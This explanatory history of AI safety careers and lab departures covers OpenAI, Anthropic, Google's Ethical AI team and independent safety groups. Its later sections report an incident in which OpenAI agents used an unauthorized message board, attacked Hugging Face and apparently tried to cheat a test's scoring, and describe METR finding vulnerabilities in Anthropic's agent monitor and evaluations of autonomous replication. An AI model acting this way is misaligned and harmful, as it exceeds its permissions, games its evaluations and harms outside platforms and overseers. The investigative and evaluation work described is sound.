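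In hindsight Christiano thought the overhang effect had been real. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra direct work that safety researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly five years earlier. But he told a reader that OpenAI's early capabilities work had still been bad on balance, because its other harms, such as the lost growth of the safety community, were larger in total. He thought both arguments he had heard at OpenAI were wrong, though they had been more plausible before GPT-3, and he suspected that people there believed them partly because they wanted to.

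Whether using up the overhang early reduces risk depends on the supply of hardware. If the number of chips is fixed, using them early leaves fewer to bring into use later. But a successful product also encourages companies to build more chips and data centres, so early spending helps to create more overhang while using up some of what exists.

He was much harsher about the present. By 2022 he thought it fairly clear that a company focused on the long-term future would not release improved systems or reveal how they worked, and probably would not develop them at all. The remaining question was how much harm these actions did, and he guessed that a year of acceleration reduced humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point.

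He compared that figure with the roughly 1% of people who die each year. If AGI would end most disease and suffering, someone who cares only about people alive today might reasonably accept a 1% risk of extinction to get it a year sooner. A commenter objected that the two were nowhere near equivalent. They are similar if only the present population counts, since 1% of eight billion people is 80 million in either case, but extinction is far worse if future generations count as well. Christiano thought OpenAI's staff cared less about future generations than he did.

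His last complaint was about the critics, who he thought treated acceleration as simply forbidden. When they did estimate its effects, he found their numbers debatable at best and often wildly overconfident. He believed this made them less able to influence the labs.

### How many days does one researcher add?

Christiano's figure can be used to estimate the harm from one more capabilities researcher. In the expert answers that 80,000 Hours collected, a defender of such jobs estimated one person's share at 1 in 6,000, based on the number of authors at the NeurIPS conference. Over ten years, that comes to about 15 hours.

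An average conference author is a poor stand-in for someone at OpenAI or DeepMind. Suppose instead that a lab has 100 researchers and produces 10% of all progress towards AGI. Both numbers are invented. If one more person increases the lab's output by 1%, the calculation is:

days saved = 3,650 × 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 3.7

To turn days into risk, take Christiano's upper limit of one percentage point for each year of acceleration.

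| | One more among 6,000 authors | One more among 100 at the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in total progress | 0.017% | 0.1% |
| Days saved over ten years | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Added risk of extinction, at most | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With eight billion people alive, an added risk of 1 in 10,000 is equivalent to 800,000 expected deaths. Someone who took the job would need to do a great deal of good to make up for that. If, again with invented numbers, 1,000 safety researchers together reduced the risk by ten percentage points over the same period, the average researcher would reduce it by 1 in 10,000, as much as the extra person at the lab adds. A safety researcher whose work had a tenth of that person's effect on capabilities would then do ten times as much good as harm.

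The result depends heavily on how much researchers differ in their effect on progress. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that time and brought powerful AI a few days closer. A 0.3% speedup over four years is 4.4 days, more than the imaginary lab researcher contributes in ten years. A researcher with one chance in 100 of finding an idea that brings AGI six months closer would also speed up its arrival by almost two days in expectation from that chance alone.

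The calculation also assumes that the lab would not have hired somebody equally good instead.

### Twenty years of work and five years to finish it

Treating each year of speed-up as equally harmful also assumes that every year before AGI is equally useful. Many people at OpenAI doubted this because they expected the best safety research to become possible only when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study. In the same set of answers from 80,000 Hours, an opponent of capabilities work replied with a hypothetical safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. In the example, the world has five years after the first AGI is built before somebody else uses one to destroy it, so research that started only after the first AGI would finish too late.

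In those five years researchers can do half of the work, since the whole would take ten. They have to do the other half beforehand, at the slower rate, and half of 20 years is 10 years. In general, if AGI arrives *t* years from now, they finish in time only if

*t*/20 + 5/10 ≥ 1

which means that *t* must be at least 10. If AGI arrives in eight years, they will have done 40% of the work by then and 90% by the deadline. Even though research goes twice as fast once AGI exists, speeding up its arrival makes them fail.

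The example works because its steps have to be done in order, which Nate Soares argued is also true of alignment. If the work could be divided among more people, a lab might hire 1,000 researchers when AGI arrived and finish in time. The value of a delay also depends on how much people can do before AGI arrives. If solving the problem without AGI would take 100 years, solving half of it would take 50, and delaying AGI by one or two years would hardly help.

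On the same numbers, researchers complete 5% of the work in a year before AGI and 10% in a year after it. If developers bring AGI one year closer by spending more now, researchers lose 5% of the work. They break even if the smaller hardware overhang slows later progress enough to give them an extra six months after AGI arrives. In these terms, Christiano believed that the world gained some of this extra time, but not enough to make up for the loss.

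### Did hardware set the pace?

Many of OpenAI's staff had reassured themselves that hardware largely determined the pace of AI, and that a few hundred researchers therefore couldn't change the date of AGI by much.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had helped write OpenAI's 2020 research on scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters. But by late 2026 he had written, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

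This weakens the old reassurance but doesn't test it directly. Kaplan was writing about recent years, and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came in large part from scale. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so a model that uses nearly 10²⁶ still needs about 300 times as much computing power. Anthropic's largest models may have used more than that. A LessWrong user replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that a statement about "most" models doesn't rule this out.

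Algorithms also depend on hardware. Researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Doubling the number of researchers without adding computers then speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. By the same formula, adding one person to a group of 100 increases the lab's progress by 0.55% instead of 1%, and the 3.7 days in the example become 2.

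Some ideas bring large gains only on large machines. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. When a company uses such an idea on a big cluster, there is no single correct way to divide credit for the gain between the researcher and the hardware.

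Better data may account for much of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements to the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/30,000 of what GPT-3 needed, so the balance at a leading lab could be quite different. But if the balance there is similar, people who collect and filter text may have sped up AI more than people who invent new designs, and a safety researcher who improves a dataset should count that as a contribution to capabilities.

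All this changes the estimate of one person's effect less than it might seem to. If half of all progress came from hardware that would have arrived anyway, the extra researcher at the imaginary lab would save 1.8 days instead of 3.7. If hardware's real share was close to zero, somebody at OpenAI who put it at half might have underestimated the harm by a factor of two, and somebody who put it at 90% would have underestimated it by a factor of ten.

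It is harder to estimate how much someone joining a lab in 2026 would add to its progress, because AI now does part of the research. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli put the share below 50% after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic probably gave its researchers. With either figure, dividing a lab's progress by the size of its staff no longer gives a sensible estimate of one person's contribution.

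## Researchers leave OpenAI and Google, 2020–2021

On 29 December 2020, seven months after it introduced GPT-3, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He and Ilya Sutskever had set its research direction together. "A handful" of colleagues were going with him to start something that would probably do more research and less product development. Sam Altman wished them well and looked forward to years of collaboration.

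The handful of departures from OpenAI turned out to be about a dozen. LessWrong readers tracked them in the comments on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Jack Clark, the head of policy, and Chris Olah, who led research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network), announced their departures on Twitter. Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph, Amanda Askell and Amodei's sister Daniela left too. Most of them went to Anthropic. Paul Christiano also left that winter, but to do theoretical research elsewhere.

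### What the leavers have said

Amodei has given most of the public explanations, many of them years later. According to The Decoder, he said he left because he no longer believed OpenAI's leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. In June 2026, he said he saw no point in arguing with people he distrusted and whose aims he didn't share (Business Today, 2026).

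Amodei's most specific grievance concerns Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. OpenAI's Charter has a "merge-and-assist" clause, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. According to *The New Yorker*'s account of the negotiations, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to keep it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that it existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him.

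The journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people, traced the distrust back to 2017 in a September 2026 article for *The Atlantic*. According to Long Yue's (龙玥) Chinese summary of the article, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Greg Brockman and Sutskever had considered raising money by auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI to governments, and Amodei told them in an email that this would make an arms race worse. OpenAI's spokesperson told Roose that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

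In a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported that the idea had started with Amodei's own efforts on safety. A policy adviser he had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman saw it as a way to raise money.

Hagey and Jin also describe ordinary office politics. Amodei fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project, felt he got too little credit, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him. In 2018 he had agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever weren't in charge, and then discovered that Altman had told them they could fire him. When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman.

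The safety concerns may still have been sincere. Someone who thinks AGI could be catastrophic has good reason to care who controls it, so the dispute over power at OpenAI was partly about safety. Altman said safety researchers left because his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, Christiano gave a calmer account of his own departure from OpenAI. He wanted to return to theory, and would probably have left sooner if he hadn't had to manage the alignment team after Geoffrey Irving moved to DeepMind. But he said the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence", because many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone and he had less reason to stay. He was reluctant to speak for them. He still thought OpenAI was a good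 place for people who wanted to align the most advanced models, because humanity might fail at alignment by doing a poor job under pressure, and teams with practice would do better.

Outsiders still can't tell how much each of the others cared about safety, commercial plans or loyalty to Amodei. *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (QbitAI (量子位), 2026), another summary of Roose's article, describes exit talks that the leavers code-named "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many staff Amodei could take, whether his group could keep research materials, and whether each side could criticise the other in public. An agreement about public criticism would help explain the polite announcement, but the talks don't prove that the two sides reached one.

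### Who stayed

*Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), by Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, corrected the widespread belief that most of the company's alignment researchers had gone to Anthropic. Hilton counted seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split. By August 2022, four were still at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic. Most of OpenAI's interpretability research, however, had stopped. Several members of Olah's former team had stayed, but most of those had moved to other work.

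One commenter thought the count was accurate but misleading, because many people had joined OpenAI out of concern for safety but worked in other roles, including engineering, and Amodei had taken a substantial number of its engineers and researchers with him. Hilton added a note that the figure wasn't meant to give a complete picture. So OpenAI kept most of its alignment team but lost many safety-minded people who had been building its models.

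OpenAI's alignment staff also grew. Jan Leike joined from DeepMind in early 2021 to lead them, and Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers and 100 capabilities researchers in August 2022. A critic put the full-time equivalent for alignment closer to 10, because he regarded projects such as InstructGPT as mostly capabilities work. Altman had reviewed a draft of Hilton's post. In March 2026 Hilton disowned many of the opinions in it and warned readers that OpenAI's leaders tended to make misleading statements.

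### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

In the month that Amodei left OpenAI, Google parted much more publicly with a critic, Timnit Gebru. She and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They mostly took no part in the effective altruist debate about existential risk and lab jobs. They had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper discussed drawbacks of large language models, including the energy needed to train them, the prejudices they pick up from unchecked text, and how easily people mistake fluent writing for understanding.

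Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions, including an explanation of who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not meet them she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group to complain about her treatment and tell colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, which she said changed nothing. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

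Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He also thought it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Some Google researchers replied that reviewers usually checked papers for sensitive information and didn't judge how well they covered the literature. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said he was sorry that the affair had led some staff to question their place at Google.

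In January Google locked Mitchell out of her account, and on 19 February it fired her. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender and about Gebru's firing.

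All sides agree that Google told its own ethics researchers to withdraw a paper critical of a technology it was investing in heavily, but they disagree about whether the reason was the paper's quality or its conclusions. Gebru's ultimatum and Mitchell's handling of documents make it hard to say what would have happened to someone who objected more quietly. The case is good evidence that a lab can overrule its internal critics, but weaker evidence that it will fire them for criticism alone.

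### Failed influence or a costly exit?

Some people took the departures from OpenAI as proof that inside influence had failed. One LessWrong reader, after hearing that Clark and Olah were also leaving, concluded that OpenAI was probably worse for AI risk than they had thought. Amodei's case is strong evidence for this view because he had nearly every advantage and still couldn't keep an important safety promise intact in a contract. He had been at an important lab for more than four years, knew its plans, and had a brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, on its board.

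But he did have some influence. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by *The Information*, says that before GPT-3's training began, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI. Their worry delayed Microsoft's investment by months. He also pushed for reviews of dangerous information, and closed much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels to other staff, a little like the internal partition that Eliezer Yudkowsky later wanted at DeepMind.

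Amodei had this much power partly because he was so useful to OpenAI. He had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas Gebru and Mitchell produced criticism that Google could more easily do without. If safety-minded researchers gain influence by doing useful capabilities work, they may have to speed up AI progress for years before anyone has a strong reason to listen to them, so their influence and the acceleration can't be treated as independent.

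Other people saw the departures as a way for staff to impose a cost. In theory, a lab should make a concession when

cost of conceding < probability that staff leave × loss if they do

OpenAI had much to lose by refusing Amodei's terms in late 2020. Altman evidently wanted him to stay, and the company went on to lose its research chief, most of its interpretability work and several of the people behind GPT-3. One likely reason it still refused is that the terms would have hurt Altman and Brockman personally, and Altman was the one deciding. A threat to leave should work better when staff want a smaller concession, such as a delay or an extra safety test.

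Researchers can also carry out a threat to quit only once. They then lose their access to plans and decisions, and the lab has fewer safety-minded staff who could make the same threat. After the protests at Google, the company apologized and changed how it handled research papers and sensitive departures, but neither researcher got her job back.

### The argument over founding Anthropic

The departures from OpenAI also created a competitor. In 2017 Amodei had written a 26-page internal paper arguing that machine intelligence depends on scale. If he was right, the largest models would be the most worth studying, and only a well-funded organisation could build them. That year he had also told 80,000 Hours' listeners that safety researchers needed to be at the forefront of AI. After he lost faith in OpenAI, the same reasoning led him to start another lab at the forefront.

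Hagey and Jin report that in his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. "Market" companies try to improve the world by selling useful products, and he put OpenAI among them. "Public-good" companies do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

A founder also avoids the hardest part of influencing a lab from within, which is winning the trust of people with different goals. NDTV quoted Amodei as advising, "Don't argue with someone else's vision." At a new lab, Olah could continue his interpretability research, and the founders could decide for themselves what to publish and release. They might also influence other labs by setting an example or competing for the same staff. But they would still face pressure to keep up with those labs, which a chief executive who cares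 about safety can't remove alone.

Critics objected that OpenAI had started in a similar way. Its founders distrusted Google and wanted someone more responsible to build AGI. They planned to do research without commercial pressure, but dropped that plan when they found out how much it would cost. Then people who distrusted OpenAI founded Anthropic. If every group that distrusts the leading labs starts its own, more labs compete to build AGI, and Ben Hoffman's 2017 argument against OpenAI applies to each new one.

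A new lab can raise the total risk even if it is more careful than existing labs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Adding a third lab with a 5% chance raises the total to 1 − 0.9² × 0.95, or about 23%. To bring it back to 19%, the newcomer would have to reduce each of the other labs' chances to about 7.7%. It could do that by spreading better safety techniques, or its founders' departure from OpenAI could slow that lab down. But if the newcomer makes the others hurry, the total rises further.

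Anthropic came under the commercial pressures that critics expected. By September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), it had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. In August 2026 Z Finance cited a reported $70 billion in annualised revenue for Anthropic, and by late November the company had listed its shares on Nasdaq. That month Fortune described an "acrimonious breakup" between Anthropic and the AI safety movement that had helped create it. Amodei's 75% is harder to check, because much of the same research makes Anthropic's models both safer and easier to sell.

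### "Freaking out" about OpenAI

In October 2021 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why its readers weren't "freaking out" about OpenAI. The user started from a tweet in which Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". If he was right, the user argued, the criticism applied to the whole AI safety movement, which had helped to make AGI a subject that rich people wanted to invest in. Until recently one could have answered that OpenAI had hired many top safety researchers, but now many of them had left. The user listed four things that a worried person might do, while saying that they weren't advocating any of them:

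- Stop giving OpenAI money.
- Stop endorsing its non-safety jobs, several of which were on 80,000 Hours' job board.
- Organise Microsoft's employees to stop the company from funding OpenAI or providing it with computing power.
- Persuade other AI organisations not to hire anyone who still had a non-safety job at OpenAI after January 2022.

The first suggestion came late, since Open Philanthropy's grant had ended in 2020. 80,000 Hours could easily have adopted the second. The hiring ban might have persuaded some people to leave before the deadline, but anyone who stayed past it would have had fewer places to go, and so less leverage from threatening to leave.

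One commenter thought the post would do more harm than good, because OpenAI was a top lab whose cooperation mattered and it was unclear what the user was accusing it of. The commenter suggested asking the departed researchers what they thought before proposing to punish their former colleagues. The user then searched for about an hour, found public addresses for five of the researchers and emailed all five. Irving replied in the thread that former staff with a negative impression felt constrained in what they could say.

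Others thought the post singled out OpenAI unfairly. One commenter replied that Leike was now running an alignment team there, and that Vicarious and Numenta, two companies also trying to build AGI, did no safety research at all. Another was worried about DeepMind too, but pointed out that OpenAI had changed more, by creating a for-profit company and losing many of its safety and policy staff.

The user had also asked whether readers were counting on Karnofsky's board seat to hold everything together. He gave the seat up that autumn.

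## Working on safety outside the labs, 2016–2022

After leaving OpenAI, Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021, according to Longterm Wiki. ARC, a nonprofit, began with theoretical work. By the end of 2022, researchers who wanted to avoid the labs could also look for work at several university groups and a few other young nonprofits.

All of this work was small in scale. In a 2023 career review, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. Jacob Hilton estimated that OpenAI alone had about 30 alignment researchers in August 2022.

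### The university groups

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, started the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016 with seven colleagues from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years and explained its reasons in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, but most of it was already earmarked, and he wouldn't have announced a new centre without much more funding. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety an ordinary part of machine learning, so that students could find the subject and established researchers could spend more time on it.

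The original grant came to $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the centre could eventually spend about $7 million a year. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, which raised the average to $2.4 million a year.

Much of CHAI's early work was mathematical and needed hardly any computing power. In "The Off-Switch Game", Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues asked when a machine would let a person switch it off. Let *U* be the value to the person of something the machine is about to do. The machine doesn't know *U*. If it acts at once, the expected value is E[*U*], and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for the person, who allows the action only when *U* is positive, the expected value is

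E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

so waiting is never worse. Suppose *U* is equally likely to be +10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and waiting is worth 5. The advantage disappears if the machine is already certain of *U*, and it shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Russell drew the lesson that designers should build machines that are unsure what people want.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where Miles Brundage and Jan Leike worked before they joined labs, was older and broader. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with an initial three years of funding from James Martin. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They had to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". FHI hired its first technical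 AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*.

Researchers who chose a university to avoid corporate managers could still lose their jobs because of decisions by academic managers, as happened at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to its closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

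Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set up a more conventional machine learning group at Berkeley in 2019. He and his students tested how models fail, often using public models and new sets of test questions. One of those students, Dan Hendrycks, co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022.

### The new nonprofits

Redwood Research, which Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and others started in 2021, was the closest equivalent to a lab's safety team outside the labs. It hired engineers to run experiments on language models. Daniel Ziegler, who had prepared for his OpenAI interview in six weeks, moved there. Open Philanthropy recommended $9.42 million for Redwood in 2021 and $10.7 million in August 2022, the latter to last 18 months. At the annual rate of CHAI's founding grant, $10.7 million would have lasted almost ten years.

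Redwood's critics thought it had grown too fast. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), an anonymous user called Omega counted just over $21 million in known funding, a third of it for running Constellation, a shared workspace. *Critiques of Redwood Research*, a summary of the same post, lists a lack of senior machine learning staff and underwhelming research among the complaints. Omega also suspected that conflicts of interest between Redwood and its main funder had made the money easier to get. The lack of senior staff matters most to a job-seeker, because a new organisation needs more than a year to develop experienced supervisors, even if it can buy computing time quickly.

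ARC was much smaller and cheaper. Christiano's central problem, which he called eliciting latent knowledge, was how to get a model to report the information it has when people can't check its answer. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR in 2022 after a doctorate at CHAI. FAR ran experiments and supported outside researchers.

### Did serious experiments need a lab?

The argument that safety researchers had to be at the forefront of AI was weaker in 2017, when Dario Amodei was making it, than it later became. A university could probably have done his team's work on simulated robots that learned from human judgments. In 2018 anyone with a good graphics card could download and run the best new language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. The systems that played Go and other hard games were out of reach because training them took far more computing power.

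GPT-3 changed this in 2020, when OpenAI let outsiders use it only through an API, a service that returns a model's output but keeps its parameters private. Outsiders therefore couldn't study the model's inner workings, and training it from scratch was too expensive for an academic group. The cloud company Lambda estimated the computing cost at $4.6 million, more than four-fifths of CHAI's five-year founding grant.

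By July 2022 there was a public model of similar size, BLOOM, but using it was still hard. At two bytes for each parameter, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, so just holding the model requires five chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training usually needs about 16 bytes per parameter, to store the corrections as well as the numbers themselves:

175 billion × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes, or 35 such chips

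Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,126,160, listed by Good Ventures, for a computing cluster at CHAI and a part-time administrator to manage it. Such a cluster is enough for a lot of research on smaller models, but not for competing with OpenAI.

Even so, outsiders got several serious results by the end of 2022:

- Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human and whose code and parameters are public. They trained an opponent specifically to find its weaknesses. A later version of the opponent won more than 97% of its games, although it was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. Superhuman average performance had hidden a gross flaw.
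- Ziegler's team at Redwood trained a filter to stop a language model from continuing stories in ways that injured someone. People looked for text that fooled the filter, and the team trained it on what they found. The time a person needed to find a new failure, with the help of a special tool, rose from 13 minutes to 26. But they could still find failures, and the team had hoped for something close to perfect reliability.
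- Collin Burns, Steinhardt and two colleagues found a way to extract yes-or-no answers from a language model's internal activity without relying on what it wrote. This was a small practical step towards ARC's problem, and public models were good enough for it.

In each case the researchers could inspect the system's internals or attack it as often as they liked. A weaker public model was often more useful to them than a stronger one available only through an API.

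Other safety work was impossible outside the labs. Training GPT-3 on human feedback, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, required access to the model's parameters. Outsiders could not test a model before its release without an invitation, or study the internal activity of the largest models while they were new. Model size also mattered for some of the most ambitious ideas. Most of the follow-up work Christiano had hoped for, such as debate, failed even on GPT-3, so an academic group with a model a hundredth as large would have learned little from trying it.

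Amodei's claim was right about training and testing the largest models, which became more important after 2020, but it was wrong as general advice to anyone who wanted to do experiments, because many of the failures that safety researchers care about also occur in smaller systems. Nobody can be sure, though, that a fix for a small system will work on a large one.

### Comparing the routes

| | Lab safety team | University group | Independent nonprofit |
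|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | The newest, including their parameters | Public models and APIs | The same, and unreleased models if a lab agrees |
| Computing power | Most, if managers approve | Least, usually | Whatever donors will pay for |
| Pay | Highest | Lowest | Often close to ordinary tech pay |
| Mentoring | Best for engineering | Depends heavily on the supervisor | Uneven, with few senior people in new groups |
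| Freedom to publish | The employer decides | Greatest | High, except where a lab shares secrets |
| Freedom to criticise labs | Limited | Greatest | High, but a lab can withdraw access |
| Main source of money | Investors and customers | Grants and the university | Often one or two large donors |

The difference in pay was smaller than many people would guess. 80,000 Hours reported that the median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, and that even small nonprofits paid competitive wages. Leading labs often paid more, and universities paid much less.

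80,000 Hours favoured the labs as training for anyone who wanted to become a good machine learning engineer. For people who wanted to lead research, it considered a doctorate practically the default, because doctoral students practise choosing and carrying out their own projects. A doctorate takes four to six years, however, and students can't easily tell beforehand whether a supervisor will be good. For Leila in 2018, the better choice depended partly on whether she wanted to build other people's experiments or design her own.

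Freedom to choose a topic matters most when the results could hurt a product. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, which solicits donations for nonprofits and academics, argues that labs have incentives to prefer solutions that improve their financial position. This is plausible, since more people inside a company would support work on a method that makes a chatbot safer and more popular than would support research showing that nobody should build the next model. But outsiders can also choose topics badly, and they get less feedback from people who know how the largest systems behave.

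### One large donor

Open Philanthropy funded much of this independent work. Its grants to CHAI, including funding for the cluster, came to $18.6 million. Redwood received $25.4 million, including $5.3 million given after the August 2022 grant. ARC received $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million that November, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. The Center for AI Safety received $5.16 million that same month, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*.

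These grants total about $51 million, well over the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, which counts against the claim that the donor had simply backed the labs. But relying so heavily on one donor was also a problem. Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood in 2021 and August 2022 came to $20.1 million, nearly all of the $21 million in Redwood funding that Omega could find. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it, Redwood would have had to shrink or find another very large donor.

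Funders other than Open Philanthropy were hard to find. One candidate was the FTX Foundation, whose money came from a cryptocurrency exchange. After the exchange collapsed in November 2022, ARC returned a $1.25 million grant to the foundation. By coincidence, Open Philanthropy granted ARC the same amount that November.

As Ben Hoffman had warned in 2017, a shared funder also gives researchers a reason to keep quiet, particularly about a lab the funder supports. But MIRI, which had taken millions from Open Philanthropy, still called OpenAI's effect on the world "robustly negative".

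### METR's access to the labs

Some outsiders also depended on the labs. In 2022 Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, started ARC Evals within ARC to test whether new models could do dangerous things. Her team concentrated on "autonomous replication", a model's ability to keep itself running on a rented server, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself. The researchers gave a model a goal and tools, carried out the steps it proposed if they were safe, and simulated the rest. If it sent an email, for example, one of the researchers received it and wrote the reply.

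ARC Evals partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its advisers were Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, whose wife had co-founded Anthropic. It tested early versions of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's model Claude. METR later explained that these tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, though many people took them for audits. Barnes's team had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. The team couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further) to bring out abilities the tests might miss, and it didn't see the final version, which was better in ways that mattered to the tests.

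The project left ARC around the end of 2023 and became METR, a separate nonprofit. It has since grown a good deal, and now lists 27 technical staff and had $13.6 million in revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, according to GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*. No donor supplied half or more of that revenue, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, so METR is less dependent on one source than Redwood was in 2022. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

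Labs have also given METR closer access to their work. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, METR reported that March. This access requires secrecy. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

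The fullest trial of this arrangement came that summer, when OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood to investigate an attack by its own agents. In July 2026 the agents, which were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test, had found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

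The three investigators had far more access than Barnes's team had to GPT-4. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke at some length with nine of its researchers, and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and private reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out in a draft that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much broader set.

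They also worked within tight limits:

- The two sides agreed on seven questions beforehand, one of which OpenAI had added. They left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether its planned fixes would work.
- The investigators couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.
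- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had to paraphrase others.
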